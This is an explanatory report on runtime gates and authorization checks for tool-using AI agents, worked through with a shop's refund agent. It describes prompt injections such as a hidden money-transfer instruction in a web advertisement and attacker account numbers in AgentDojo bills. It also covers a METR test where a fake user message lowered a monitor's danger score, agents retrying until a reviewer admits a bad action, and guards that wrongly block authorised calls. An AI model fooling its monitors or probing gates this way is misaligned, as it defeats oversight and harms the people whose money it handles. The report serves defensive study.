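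A language model does not always keep a guarantee, so Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, attach a probability to each contract. They chain three layers of checks, where each layer's guarantee is the next layer's assumption. The user layer checks the plan against the user's intent and the rules before the agent observes anything. The operational layer checks that the operator has certified the agent to act in the current conditions. The functional layer controls the action while it happens. Their example is a care-home robot with three rooms to visit. For a refund, the layers might check the plan against the refund policy, then check the live order record, then check the payment as it goes through.

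Bensalem and colleagues give the layers illustrative success rates of 95%, 90% and 92%. The failure rates are then 5%, 10% and 8%. In the worst case these failures never coincide, so 23% of runs contain one, and the chance that all three guarantees hold is at least 77%:

P(safe) ≥ 0.95 + 0.90 + 0.92 − 2 = 0.77

An operator who knows how each layer performs on cases that the earlier layers passed can calculate the exact figure. With illustrative rates of 94% and 96% for the later layers, it is:

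P(safe) = 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96 = 0.857

Even that would leave about 143 of the shop's 1,000 daily requests with a broken guarantee. Strong layers also can't make up for a weak one. If the operational layer's rate dropped to 75%, the minimum would fall from 77% to 62%, and raising the other two layers' rates to 99% would restore it only to 73%.

Bensalem and colleagues argue that safe deployment needs at least three layers, because some of the information each check needs does not exist until later. This argument is convincing for a robot, whose movements nobody can check before it moves, but less so for a refund, which takes a single call and leaves little to control while it happens. The probabilities are also hard to estimate, because each step in a run depends on earlier ones, layers that share a model can fail together, and a model update means measuring everything again. For now, the researchers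 regard the figures as targets for certification.

### Delegation envelopes

In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) check each action against a delegation envelope, the set of actions that an organisation has approved in advance. An action is inside the envelope if it fits the task, rests on acceptable evidence, follows a permitted procedure and has the right authority behind it. In their example, an agent rebooking a business trip may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin stays the same, the fare rises by no more than 200 and the seat availability data is less than 15 minutes old. Near the fare limit, the agent asks first. Outside the envelope, it escalates or does nothing.

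Software often has to judge these requirements from free text, so it can only estimate whether they hold. Armesto and Kolb then allow an action *a* if:

Pr(all four requirements hold) ≥ α(*R*(*a*))

*R*(*a*) is the severity of the action, and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. The shop might require 90% confidence for a £5 voucher and 99.5% for a £100 refund. The expected loss from a wrong payment would then be at most 50p in each case.

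The quality of the formula's decisions depends on how accurate the probability is. The agent's own confidence is a poor estimate because it tracked success only weakly in Rabanser and colleagues' tests. The shop's record of outcomes on similar requests would be a better one.

An envelope also needs rules for sequences, because two permitted steps can be dangerous together. Armesto and Kolb give the example of an organisation that lets an employee draft a payment or approve one, but not both for the same payment. Similarly, the refund agent might be allowed to update a customer's card details and to refund the card on file, but doing both in one run could send the money to a thief.

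They propose measuring two opposite errors: acting without permission, and escalating actions that were already allowed. An agent that escalates everything would never make the first error but would be useless. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiments.

### Trust-to-risk ratios

*SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), bases the decision on one number, trust divided by risk. Trust is the product of five scores between 0 and 1, which cover the source of the agent's information, the model's certainty, the consistency of its conclusions, the tool it plans to use and the safety of what that tool returns. Risk is the largest of three scores, for confidentiality, irreversibility and how far the damage could spread. The agent acts if the ratio is above an upper threshold and asks the user if it is between that and a lower threshold. The system blocks the action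 if the ratio is below the lower threshold.

In one of their examples, a web advertisement contains a hidden instruction for the agent to transfer money. They score the source at 0.1, the reading of the instruction at 0.9, the fit with the user's intentions at 0.3 and the risk at 1.0, which gives a ratio of 0.027, far below their threshold of 1.5. Another example is based on a reported incident in which a phone agent tapped the screen at inhuman speed to buy tickets, and payment and messaging services froze users' accounts. Its ratio is 0.2, against a threshold of 1.2. The researchers assigned these scores themselves, knowing what had gone wrong, so the examples illustrate the formula but don't test it.

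Multiplying the trust scores lets one very low score block an action that an average might allow. Trust can't exceed 1, so with a threshold of 1.2 the agent can never act alone on anything with a risk above 0.83. If all five trust scores are 0.9, their product is 0.59, and the risk limit drops to 0.49. In the advertisement example, the system would have blocked the transfer even with perfect trust. A shop that wants a person to approve every high-risk action could write that as a rule, which would be easier to inspect.

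### One score or separate conditions?

Many systems use a weighted sum, in which a good result on one measure can compensate for a bad result on another. *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (Shihab, Felde and colleagues, 2026) calculates an agent's readiness as 0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk and uses it to set an authority level from 0 to 5. An agent with perfect trust and stability would score 0.6 at maximum risk and could still hold level 3.

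*Right-to-Act* (2026) argues that a score of this kind cannot protect a requirement that must hold on its own, because good enough signals elsewhere can bring the total to the threshold even when the requirement has failed. On this view, no choice of weights helps unless it turns the score into a set of hard conditions. Besanson (2026), in *One Gate Is Not Enough*, instead uses scores to choose among actions that the hard conditions already allow. For example, once the shop has established that the customer is entitled to either a refund or a replacement, it could use a score to choose between them.

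*AgentAudit* (2026) computes a weighted trust score out of 100 from ten components, but caps the total at 30 if security, tool faithfulness or execution integrity scores 29.9 or below. The cap prevents high scores on other components from hiding a critical failure, although a security score of 30 doesn't trigger it.

*Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) shows the problem with an example from a software vendor's introductory documentation. The vendor's system quarantines a message when a weighted sum of three risk probabilities reaches 0.6. The weights are 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25. A message that is 85% likely to be a request for login credentials contributes 0.45 × 0.85, or 0.38, and passes if the other risks are absent. It would pass even at 100%, with a score of 0.45. A message certain to carry both of the other risks would also pass, at 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. The same vendor's guide to guardrails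 instead gives each hazard its own threshold.

### The Runtime Assurance Contract

Zabolotnii's alternative, the Runtime Assurance Contract, has six parts:

- The autonomy boundary sorts proposed actions into those the agent may take, those that need review and those it may not take.
- Eligibility rules specify which component, such as a particular model version, may do which task.
- A transition policy selects the next step, such as acting, checking, retrying, escalating or stopping.
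- The human-authority part names who reviews decisions, their deadline and how much work they can handle.
- An evidence record logs every step, with the versions of the rules and components involved.
- A set of hard conditions can veto the action.

The agent may take an action only if the transition policy selects it and every applicable hard condition passes. A condition can pass, fail or be unknown, and an unknown result blocks the action just as a failure does. If the shop's identity service times out, for instance, the refund has to wait. The table applies Zabolotnii's minimum set of conditions to the refund agent.

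| Hard condition | What must be true | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds | The refund is within £100, or staff have approved it | Escalate, wait or stop |
| Context | The order record is current and traceable | Fetch the record again |
| Evidence | The log entry is complete and its sources are valid | Verify the missing item, or escalate |
| Eligibility | The shop has approved this model version for refunds | Switch to an approved version, or stop |
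| Supervision | A qualified reviewer can respond in time, if the refund needs review | Wait or stop |
| Resolution | No earlier failure in the run remains open | Retry, escalate or stop |

Zabolotnii derives five invariants, which are properties that must hold at all times:

1. A learned component, such as a language model, cannot authorise a consequential action or change its own boundary.
2. A failed or unknown mandatory condition blocks the action.
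3. Low confidence may reduce the agent's freedom, but high confidence does not waive a check.
4. If a required review is unavailable or late, the agent waits or stops, and the system never approves the action automatically.
5. A missing log record counts as a failure in operation, rather than as paperwork to complete later.

A test by METR, which evaluates AI models, illustrates the reason for the first invariant. Zabolotnii reports that METR used a language model to score tool calls for danger and held any call that scored 3 or more out of 10. When testers added a fake user message to the text the model was scoring, the average score of one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and the action scored below the threshold in 12 of 30 runs.

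An approval applies only to the version of an action that the reviewer saw. If an employee approves a refund of £80 and the agent changes it to £90, the approval lapses. Besanson describes a similar problem with automatic checks that can correct an action as well as refuse it. For example, one check may confirm that a £90 refund is under the limit before another corrects the price and raises the refund to £110, an amount the first check hasn't tested. Besanson's solution is to run every check again on the corrected action before it takes effect.

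### When a score matches the conditions

Zabolotnii also proves exactly when a weighted score makes the same decisions as separate conditions. The proof assumes that both methods use the same yes-or-no detectors. Separate conditions refuse an action if any detector fires. The score adds up the weights of the detectors that fire and refuses if the total reaches a threshold. The proof also assumes that all the weights and the threshold are positive, and that each detector fires alone in at least one case.

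1. If no detector fires, the score is zero, which is below the threshold. Both methods allow the action.
2. Suppose the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight. Any detector that fires brings the score up to the threshold by itself, so both methods refuse.
3. Suppose instead that the threshold is greater than some detector's weight. When that detector fires alone, the score stays below the threshold. The score allows the action, but the separate conditions refuse it.

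The two methods therefore agree on every case exactly when the threshold is no greater than the smallest weight. In the vendor's example, the threshold would have to be 0.25 or less, but the vendor used 0.6. At 0.25, a bad result from any one detector is enough to refuse the action, whatever the other detectors find.

Besanson proves the corresponding result for scores that add points for each check an action passes. With the same weights, an action that fails only the least important check scores 0.75, so the threshold must be above 0.75 to protect every condition. An earlier draft of Besanson's paper claimed that essentially any such score would allow some action that fails a check. A reviewer found a counterexample, with three checks worth one point each and a threshold of 2.5, and Besanson withdrew the claim. *Right-to-Act* is correct that a score must behave like hard conditions to protect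 them, but these results show that a suitable threshold is enough to make it do so.

The equivalence does not extend to probabilities. At a threshold of 0.25, the system would stop the likely credential request, which scores 0.38. But a message with an 85% probability of only the lowest-weighted risk would score 0.21 and pass. Separate conditions also have a weakness, because each needs its own cut-off. If every cut-off were 50%, a message with a 40% probability of each risk would pass all three conditions, although its weighted sum of 0.40 would be enough to stop it. The shop could therefore use hard conditions for facts that software can establish, such as the payee and the amount, and a score to pick out suspicious requests for staff to review.

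### What the experiments found

Zabolotnii tested the decision rules on a coding agent that proposes changes to files. The 174 constructed cases consisted of 63 changes that the system should block, 24 that needed human review and 87 harmless ones. Some of the bad changes wrote outside the permitted folder, hid a password in encoded text or quietly disabled tests. For comparison, a simpler rule checked only the declared file path and the format of the change.

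| Result | Separate conditions | Score, published setting | Score, tuned | Path and format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed, of 63 to block | 0 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| Allowed, of 24 to review | 0 | 24 | 0 | 24 |
| Refused, of 87 harmless | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The score performed badly at its published setting, but after tuning it matched the separate conditions on every case, including the two wrong refusals. Zabolotnii knew the answers while tuning it, and 30 of the 114 combinations of weights and thresholds tried gave a perfect match. An operator choosing a combination in advance might not pick one of those 30. Separate conditions don't require this search, although someone still has to choose and test each one.

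The zeros are less impressive than they look because they came from a second run on the same cases. On the first run, the separate conditions allowed 7 of the 24 changes that needed review, and Zabolotnii improved the detectors before running the cases again.

A fairer test used 124 new cases written by OpenAI's Codex, which was given the policy and a description of the checks but not the detectors or earlier results. Of 79 bad changes, the separate conditions and the tuned score allowed the same 35, while the published setting allowed 78. Some of the 35 were debatable, such as dummy passwords that the detector is designed to ignore. After reviewing each case, Zabolotnii counted 16 clear misses among 62 changes that the detectors should have caught, or 26%.

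Another experiment compared the full contract with a separately written program that followed the same policy for merging code and also kept track of approvals, versions, deadlines and retries. Two language-model judges labelled 72 attempted actions, and both programs matched every label. This is evidence that ordinary software can carry out the policy, but not that the contract's design is better than another careful implementation.

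Keeping track of earlier steps improved the results across 18 short scenarios that Zabolotnii wrote by hand. The full contract gave the intended result in all 18, compared with 12 for a version that checked only the current conditions and 13 for one that accepted out-of-date approvals. Because Zabolotnii also wrote the expected results, the scenarios show what the extra record-keeping does but not how often it would help in practice.

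### Missing detectors

The 35 bad changes got past both methods because none of the detectors fired. The 16 clear misses included passwords split across several lines and settings that switched off whole groups of tests. No positive threshold would have caught the 35 changes, because they all scored zero. Besanson reports the same limit for combinations of several kinds of check, which still miss any type of error that no individual check covers.

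Suppose a customer returns a box of stones instead of the kettle they bought. The customer's identity is genuine, the refund is £40, the payee is correct and the order record is current. Every condition passes, so the refund goes through and the shop loses the money. Adding a check on the contents of returned parcels would catch this, but adjusting weights would not. Even a gate that withstands repeated proposals, which the next section examines, can enforce only the conditions someone has given it.

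The tests also show how a shop might find such gaps. After one round of repairs, coverage looked complete on Zabolotnii's own cases, but cases from an independent writer soon showed that it wasn't. Someone who hasn't seen the shop's checks should therefore write some of its test requests. Once the shop has used those requests to improve its checks, it needs new ones to measure them again.

### The cost of refusing too much

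Adding conditions also creates more ways to refuse legitimate requests. *TACT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents that use tools, also tests each defence on 1,242 harmless conversations. A guard that enforced a policy checklist blocked at least one call in 24.7% of them, compared with 2.6% for a guard on tools. Of the 374 calls that the policy guard blocked, 322 were authorised, whereas every call that the tool guard blocked was unauthorised.

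The policy guard later allowed 175 of the authorised calls it had blocked, after a step such as asking the customer to confirm. It never allowed the other 147, which were in 101 conversations, and 100 of those conversations failed. Overall, 174 harmless conversations failed with the policy guard, compared with 91 with no defence.

Having a second model review flagged calls helps only somewhat. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) describes a system that flags tool calls that go beyond what a task needs, then has another model review them. The reviewer cleared 23 of the 73 harmless calls that the system had flagged, and about a third of harmless tasks still had a flagged call. The reviewer could not see what the tools had returned, so it couldn't check where the details of a call came from.

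False refusals were much rarer in Zabolotnii's tests, at 2 of 87 harmless changes in the original cases and 1 of 45 in the independent ones. Those cases were constructed, so the rates do not predict how often a working system would refuse real customers. Zabolotnii also warns that blocking by default can do harm, for example by delaying medical care.

For the refund agent, the shop can at least estimate the financial cost. Suppose its conditions wrongly held up 80 requests a day, and each took £4 of staff time to resolve. That would cost £320 a day, so the conditions would need to prevent at least four wrongful £100 refunds a day to pay for themselves. If they prevented only two, the shop could look for the condition that caused most of these delays and make it more precise.

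## Can a gate keep actions safe whatever the agent proposes?

A gate that refuses every refund above £100 protects the shop equally well from a careful agent and a reckless one. Aerospace engineers have long used this idea to get good performance from control software that is too complex to verify. It carries over only partly to AI agents, because the gate must be able to check the requirements from reliable facts. Where it does carry over, an operator could accept wide variation in what an agent proposes, and even replace the model, without repeating the safety argument.

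### The Simplex architecture

Computer scientist Lui Sha set out the principle in a 2001 article, "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system has the safety of one and the features of the other. The Simplex architecture does this with a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple verified controller, and a rule for switching between them.

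Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers have verified a slow sorting program but cannot verify a fast one. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any, and they set a timer. When the program finishes, a short check runs through the list once to confirm the items are in order. If the check fails or the time runs out, the slow program sorts the list instead. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that this would still hold if a person did the fast sorting.

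An aircraft rarely allows such a check, because nobody can tell at the time whether a steering command is the correct one. The switching rule therefore tests something weaker, namely whether the simple controller could still recover:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The switching software works out what state the command would lead to.
3. If the simple controller could keep the aircraft stable from that state, the command goes ahead.
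4. If the command might lead to instability, the software rejects it and the simple controller takes over.

Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example. Its normal controller was new and sophisticated. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can stabilise.

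Engineers still have to verify that faults in such a system's complex controller cannot corrupt the switching software or the simple controller. They also have to verify that the simple controller runs on time and works despite those faults.

### Shielding

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software learns by trial and error from rewards, use a similar component called a shield. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues compute the shield in advance from a formal safety requirement and a simplified model of the environment. They can place it before the learner, to supply a list of safe actions, or after the learner, to replace only unsafe actions. Either way, the shield interferes as little as possible and does not depend on how the learner works internally.

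The computation treats safety as a game between the system and its environment. The shield allows only moves after which the system can keep avoiding unsafe states, whatever the environment does. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

The refund agent also needs a check that looks ahead. Suppose a customer paid £90 for an order, and refunds on an order may never exceed its price. Staff have approved a £70 refund that has not yet gone out, and the agent proposes another £30. A check on past payments would allow the £30, since nothing has been paid out yet. A shield would refuse it now, because the total would reach £100 once the £70 went out.

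The model of the environment can be coarse, but it has to allow for everything the real environment might do. If the shop's model left out refunds that staff approve by phone, the shield would miss some of these cases.

### How retries defeat a good check

*Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examines exactly when the safety argument can rest on the gate alone. The paper begins with a common kind of gate that fails. This gate tests each proposed action separately and has a known probability of admitting a bad one. A language model that reviews each refund would be an example.

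Suppose the reviewer wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals. The agent proposes a refund to which the customer isn't entitled, the reviewer refuses, and the agent tries another amount or another reason. If the reviewer's errors are independent, the chance that it admits at least one bad proposal in *k* tries is:

1 − (1 − 0.05)^*k*

This comes to 40% after 10 tries and 92% after 50. It can happen without any bad intent, because agents normally retry after a refusal. A planner that generates many candidates and executes the first one admitted has the same effect.

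The chance is highest when the reviewer's errors never overlap, not when they are independent. It is then 5% times the number of tries, so it reaches 50% after 10 and 100% after 20. If the reviewer instead makes the same mistake on every version of a proposal, the chance stays at 5% however many times the agent retries. A shop usually won't know which case it is in, but it could cap the number of tries. With a cap of three, the chance is at most 15%. The 5% figure applies to one proposal, but the shop's losses depend on the whole series.

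### Certifying a set of actions

Wan and colleagues fix this by having the gate commit to a set of permitted actions before it checks the agent's proposal. They call an action viable if it meets the safety requirement and leaves the fallback able to take over. The gate makes an error if its permitted set contains even one action that is not viable. If every action in the set is viable, the agent cannot take a non-viable action, even if it tries 50 times or studies the set and picks the worst member.

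A rule can define the set of allowed actions without listing them. For example, "Any refund up to £100 to the card used for the order" defines a set, and software can test whether a proposed action belongs to it. The actions a reviewer would admit also form a set, even if it checks proposals one at a time. If there are 50 bad candidates and the reviewer has an independent 5% chance of admitting each one, there is a 92% chance that the set contains at least one bad action, which is why the 5% figure was misleading.

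The researchers prove that the highest chance any agent has of executing a bad action in one step equals the chance that the set contains one. A proposal is executed only if it is in the set, so a bad one can get through only if the set contains it. A worst-case agent that could recognise the bad action would reach this limit by choosing it whenever it was in the set.

Over a run of *T* steps, with αₜ as the highest probability of a bad set at step *t*, the bound is:

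P(any violation) ≤ α₁ + α₂ + … + α_T + η

The last term, η, is the risk in the fallback's certificate, which is the engineers' argument that viable actions and the fallback together keep the system safe. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Suppose the certificate holds and every set in the run contains only viable actions.
2. At each step, the system then either executes a viable action or engages the fallback from a state that the certificate covers.
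3. The certificate guarantees that such a run never violates the requirement.
4. A violation therefore needs a failed certificate or at least one bad set, and the probability that any of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities.

The agent's behaviour appears nowhere in the bound. A provider could replace the model halfway through a run, even with a hostile one, and the bound would still hold under these conditions:

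- **No bypass.** The agent has no way to act except through the gate, and the fallback engages whenever its proposal is outside the set.
- **No reliance on the agent's unverified claims.** The set stays sound whatever the agent writes.
- **A valid certificate.** Its failure probability is at most η for every possible agent.
- **Uniform step risks.** Each αₜ holds for every agent and every history it could produce. A rate that the shop measured with last month's model doesn't qualify.

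There is also a technical condition on the mathematics, which always holds when the possible actions can be listed.

The first two conditions are easy to break by accident. Suppose 2% of payments go through an old administration tool that has no gate, and 10% of the agent's proposals are bad. About 0.2% of payments would be bad however good the gate was, and a worse agent would raise that figure. Waiving a check when the agent reports high confidence, which Zabolotnii's contract forbids, is also a bypass, because an agent could always report high confidence. The agent's suggestions are harmless if they can only remove actions from the set.

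The theorem also assumes a single gate, and two gates that each work correctly can fail together. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two agents that each see only their own spending, keep within the rules, and jointly exceed a $100,000 budget. In the shop, a customer might ask for the same £60 refund by chat and by email. Two copies of the agent each find no earlier refund for the order, and each pays £60. To prevent this, one gate has to check the total and record each payment before it processes the next.

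### A 100-step run

Suppose the gate makes 100 decisions, each with at most a 0.01% chance of a bad set, and the certificate's risk is 0.1%. The chance of any violation is then at most:

100 × 0.01% + 0.1% = 1.1%

At 5% a step, the sum would be over 500%, which is no guarantee. Even 0.01% a step is too much for a busy shop. With one payment decision for each of 1,000 daily requests, the bound is 10.1% for a day and passes 100% within ten days.

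Making the gate's calculation deterministic stops the sum from growing. Wan and colleagues divide the risk at each step into the risk that the gate has the facts wrong and the risk that it reaches the wrong decision from the facts it has. An exact comparison, such as whether an amount is at most £100, adds nothing to the second risk. The bound then becomes Γ + η, where Γ is the chance that the true state is ever outside the range of states the gate treats as possible. If Γ is 0.5% for the 100-step run, the total is 0.6%, however many proposals the agent makes.

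Γ has to cover all the facts together for the whole period. If the gate relies on 13 independent estimates that are each right 95% of the time, all 13 are right only 51% of the time. The risk of error also grows with repeated checks against a stale order record. The researchers advise keeping all the statistical uncertainty in the estimate of the state, where better data can reduce it, and none in the decision rule.

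Simplex is the special case in which the gate checks one proposal at a time, observes the full state and switches by a fixed rule, which leaves only η. Shielding is another special case, with a finite set of states.

### When the gate cannot tell two states apart

If the state is uncertain, the gate can permit only actions that are viable in every state consistent with its information, and there may be very few of these. In the previous section's example, a customer returns a box of stones instead of a kettle. The shop's records show "parcel received" both for that customer and for an honest one, but a refund is right only for the honest one.

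Wan and colleagues prove a limit on any gate in this position:

α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the gate's allowed risk of a bad set when the box holds stones, and β is the chance that it refuses a refund when the box holds a kettle. δ measures how well the evidence separates the two cases, from 0 if it looks the same in both to 1 if it never overlaps. The gate approves a refund with probability at least 1 − β when the box holds a kettle and at most α when it holds stones. Since the gate decides only from the evidence, these probabilities can differ by at most δ. So 1 − β ≤ α + δ, which rearranges to the result.

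If the evidence is identical in both cases and the shop will accept a 5% chance of approving stones, the gate can approve at most 5% of the honest customers.

| What the gate can observe | δ | Most honest refunds it can approve at 5% risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Parcel received" only | 0 | 5% |
| Rough parcel weight | 0.6 | 65% |
| Careful weight and an X-ray | 0.9 | 95% |

The values of δ are invented, and a thief who chose stones of the right weight would lower the second value. A more capable agent doesn't change the limit, because the limit is about what the gate observes.

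The shop has several ways around this problem. It could open every parcel before the request reaches the gate, so that the doubtful case never arises. The gate could permit only actions that suit both cases, such as telling the customer that the parcel has arrived, or it could pass the request to staff. Or the shop could accept the loss on some boxes of stones, which is a reasonable commercial choice but gives up the strict guarantee.

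### Rules on tool calls

Most software agents affect the world through tool calls, which are a natural place for a gate because ordinary code can inspect their names and arguments. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for writing a gate's rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check, and what to do if the condition is true. In one example, the trigger is a money transfer, the condition is that the recipient is not a family member, and the response is to ask the user. Other responses are to stop, to run a predefined action, or to have a language model reconsider.

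The researchers tested hand-written rules on a coding agent instructed to do risky things. The rules flagged 333 of the 422 programs it tried to run. Of the other 89, 58 were in two categories where the agent had not written the flaw. Without those categories, the rules caught about 91%. The researchers then inspected the flagged programs and let 58 of them through as harmless. For a household robot, the rules cut the completion of hazardous tasks to zero in all ten categories, while success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds. The researchers wrote the coding rules from the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, so the coding figures show how well rules work against known dangers.

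Rules written by a language model did worse. OpenAI's o1 wrote rules that caught 87% of the risky code and prevented five of eight traffic violations. One of its rules for the robot banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant.

Each task needs different permissions, so in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) a language model reads the user's request and writes a policy of "allow" and "forbid" rules. The gate applies the "forbid" rules first and blocks any call that no rule allows. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. If it would, someone must approve the change; otherwise the change takes effect at once.

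The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in emails, files and other text that an agent reads. Progent reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. To imitate a careless user, the researchers had the system approve every request for wider permissions, so this reduction came from the policies alone. When a person reviewed the policies, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of policy changes asked for wider permissions, so the reviewer would have few changes to check.

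*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) uses permissions that already exist. Services such as Gmail group their functions into scopes, and users grant scopes to outside applications. MiniScope calculates the smallest set of scopes that covers a task, asks the user to approve it, and checks every call against what the user has granted. It added 1–6% to response time. When the researchers asked language models to choose the scopes, commercial models found the smallest set in 70–83% of cases and open models in 20–34%. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, the confirmation rate ranged from 18% to 60%, depending on the type of user.

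MiniScope does not stop a harmful call within a scope that the user has granted. A "refunds" scope would let the shop's agent refund any order to any card. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore distinguishes between permission to see a tool, to use it at a given step, and to use it with given arguments. Developers often enforce only the first. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) reports an audit of agent frameworks that control by default which tools an agent has but do not authorise each call.

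### From a written policy to working rules

Someone still has to turn a refund policy into rules, and the gate will enforce any mistakes they make. Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, used a language model to extract rules from written airline and retail policies. "Authenticate the user before any action" became a rule that blocked every tool until the user had been authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could proceed. Other rules referred to arguments that their tools did not have. After automatic checks and a vote over repeated extractions, only 10 of 79 candidate rules for the airline and 5 of 53 for retail remained.

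On τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, the surviving rules reduced policy violations among calls that changed the database from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% (40 of 582 calls) for the shop. The gate was deterministic, but a gate guarantees only that calls follow its own rules, which may be weaker than the policy they came from.

The gate also made the agent more consistent. The airline agent's pass^5 (the rate of success in all five runs) was 51% of its single-run success rate without the gate and 67% with it. Some runs that went wrong seem to have recovered because the gate blocked a wrong action and left the agent to find another.

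Yu and colleagues also reran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with a smaller open model both as the agent and as the policy writer. These are the results beside the original ones:

| Gate | Successful attacks, without → with | Legitimate tasks completed, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Progent, all four AgentDojo domains (Shi and colleagues) | 39.9% → 1.0% | 79.4% → 76.3% |
| Progent, banking rerun (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% → 5.6% | 79.2% → 62.5% |
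| NOMOS, banking (Yu and colleagues) | 46.5% → 0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |

The banking figures for legitimate work come from only 16 tasks, so the difference between Progent and NOMOS could be chance. The 16 attacks that got past Progent are more informative. They all came from requests such as "pay the bill, like last month" or "send them the difference", in which the user never names the account to pay. A policy based on the request couldn't specify the right account, so Progent let the attacker's account number through.

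NOMOS instead applied the bank policy's fixed rule that the agent may pay only accounts the user has named or paid before. This stopped every payment to the attacker. It also stopped a legitimate bill payment, because the correct account number appeared only in the bill, where an attacker could equally have put their own. No evidence available to the gate separated the two cases, which is the same limit as with the box of stones.

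Generic rules may raise even more false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a study of recorded runs in which such rules fired on 29.3% of the harmless runs.

### Rules for the refund agent

The shop could put all its payment rules in one gate, and only that gate would have the password to the payment service. The gate would run the limit, payee and identity checks from the previous section. It would also block any refund that would bring the order's total refunds, including pending ones, above the price paid.

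The gate would read the order, card and identity result from the shop's own systems and ignore whatever the agent writes about them. If the gate refuses, the agent receives the reason and can try something else or pass the case to staff.

Suppose a customer persuades the agent to pay £150, and the agent proposes it 50 times with different explanations. The gate refuses all 50, whereas the reviewer with a 5% error rate would have had a 92% chance of admitting at least one. The agent might then propose two payments of £75, which are each within the £100 limit on single payments. If the order cost £90, the rule on the total blocks the second payment, but if it cost £200, both go through. To prevent that, the shop would have to apply the £100 limit to the order as a whole. Retrying cannot make this gate misapply a rule, but it gives the agent many chances to find a payment that the rules allow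 and the shop didn't intend.

### Where the analogy fails

Simplex depends on a model of which states are safe. Engineers can calculate whether an aircraft is stable, but nobody has an equation for whether a company's files or customer relationships are in a safe state. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) want to use Simplex for vehicles and robots that contain large AI models, but they acknowledge in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that even for these machines, an explicit model of the surroundings is hard to build and often incomplete. Bensalem and colleagues point out that software agents can also fail in more ways than anyone can list in advance.

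The second difficulty is finding a substitute for the agent. The Boeing 777's secondary controller can fly the aircraft, and the slow program can sort the list, but few software tasks have a simple, verified program that can do them. *GURU* (2026) describes engineering systems that do have one, such as a validated solver or a collision-avoidance algorithm, and the Simplex pattern fits those systems well. A shop could verify a small program that issues refunds for parcels that never left the depot, but most requests would have to wait in a queue. Waiting is acceptable for a refund but may not be when an agent has moved half of a database to a new server.

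The third is a statement of what the user wants in a form that software can check, such as "the list is in order" but not "pay the bill, like last month." *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) adds that agents tend to fail through faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware, and it leaves open whether these methods transfer to language models.

Some developers of similar tools are careful about what they claim. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate checker to judge proposed actions for industrial plants, but states that its system does not inherit Simplex's formal guarantees. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) presents a permission system for agents and claims only that the system makes their actions easier to govern and inspect.

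These gaps limit which requirements a gate can guarantee, but they don't affect a requirement that is a plain fact about a tool call. For the refund agent, the guarantees divide like this:

| Requirement | Does it hold whatever the agent proposes? | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic payment is above £100 | Yes | The agent has no other route to the payment service |
| Money goes only to the card used for the order | Yes | The order record is correct |
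| Refunds never exceed the price paid | Yes | One gate checks and records every refund, including those from staff |
| The customer is who they claim to be | Partly | The identity service's error rate, which is part of Γ |
| The returned box contains the kettle | No | Someone would have to look inside |
| The customer is entitled to the refund | Only where the policy is a matter of record, such as a 30-day limit | The rest needs judgement |
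| The agent's message to the customer is true | No | These rules check tool calls and leave the text alone |

When the provider replaces the model, the shop doesn't have to argue the first three again, but it does have to remeasure how useful the agent is, because a worse agent will propose more refunds that the gate refuses. If the gate refused refunds on 30% of requests, staff would receive 300 extra cases a day, even though no payment had broken a rule.

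## Does comparing several agents' answers reduce the risk?

A gate cannot make some decisions that need judgement, such as whether a photograph shows damage by the courier or by the customer. For these, an operator can collect several answers and compare them. The simplest method, repeated sampling, runs one model several times on the same request. Software can then take a majority vote or apply an agreement threshold, such as acting only if all three answers match and otherwise passing the case to staff. The operator can also have a different model check the first one's answer. These methods work well when errors have unrelated causes, but much less well when the same cause makes several answers wrong.

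### Errors over many steps

Small error rates matter most in long tasks, because success rates multiply across the steps of a run, just as they do across repeated runs in pass^k. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete a four-step refund 96% of the time but a 100-step task only 37% of the time, assuming its errors are independent and any error ruins the result. Real agents sometimes notice and fix their mistakes, so 37% may be too low.

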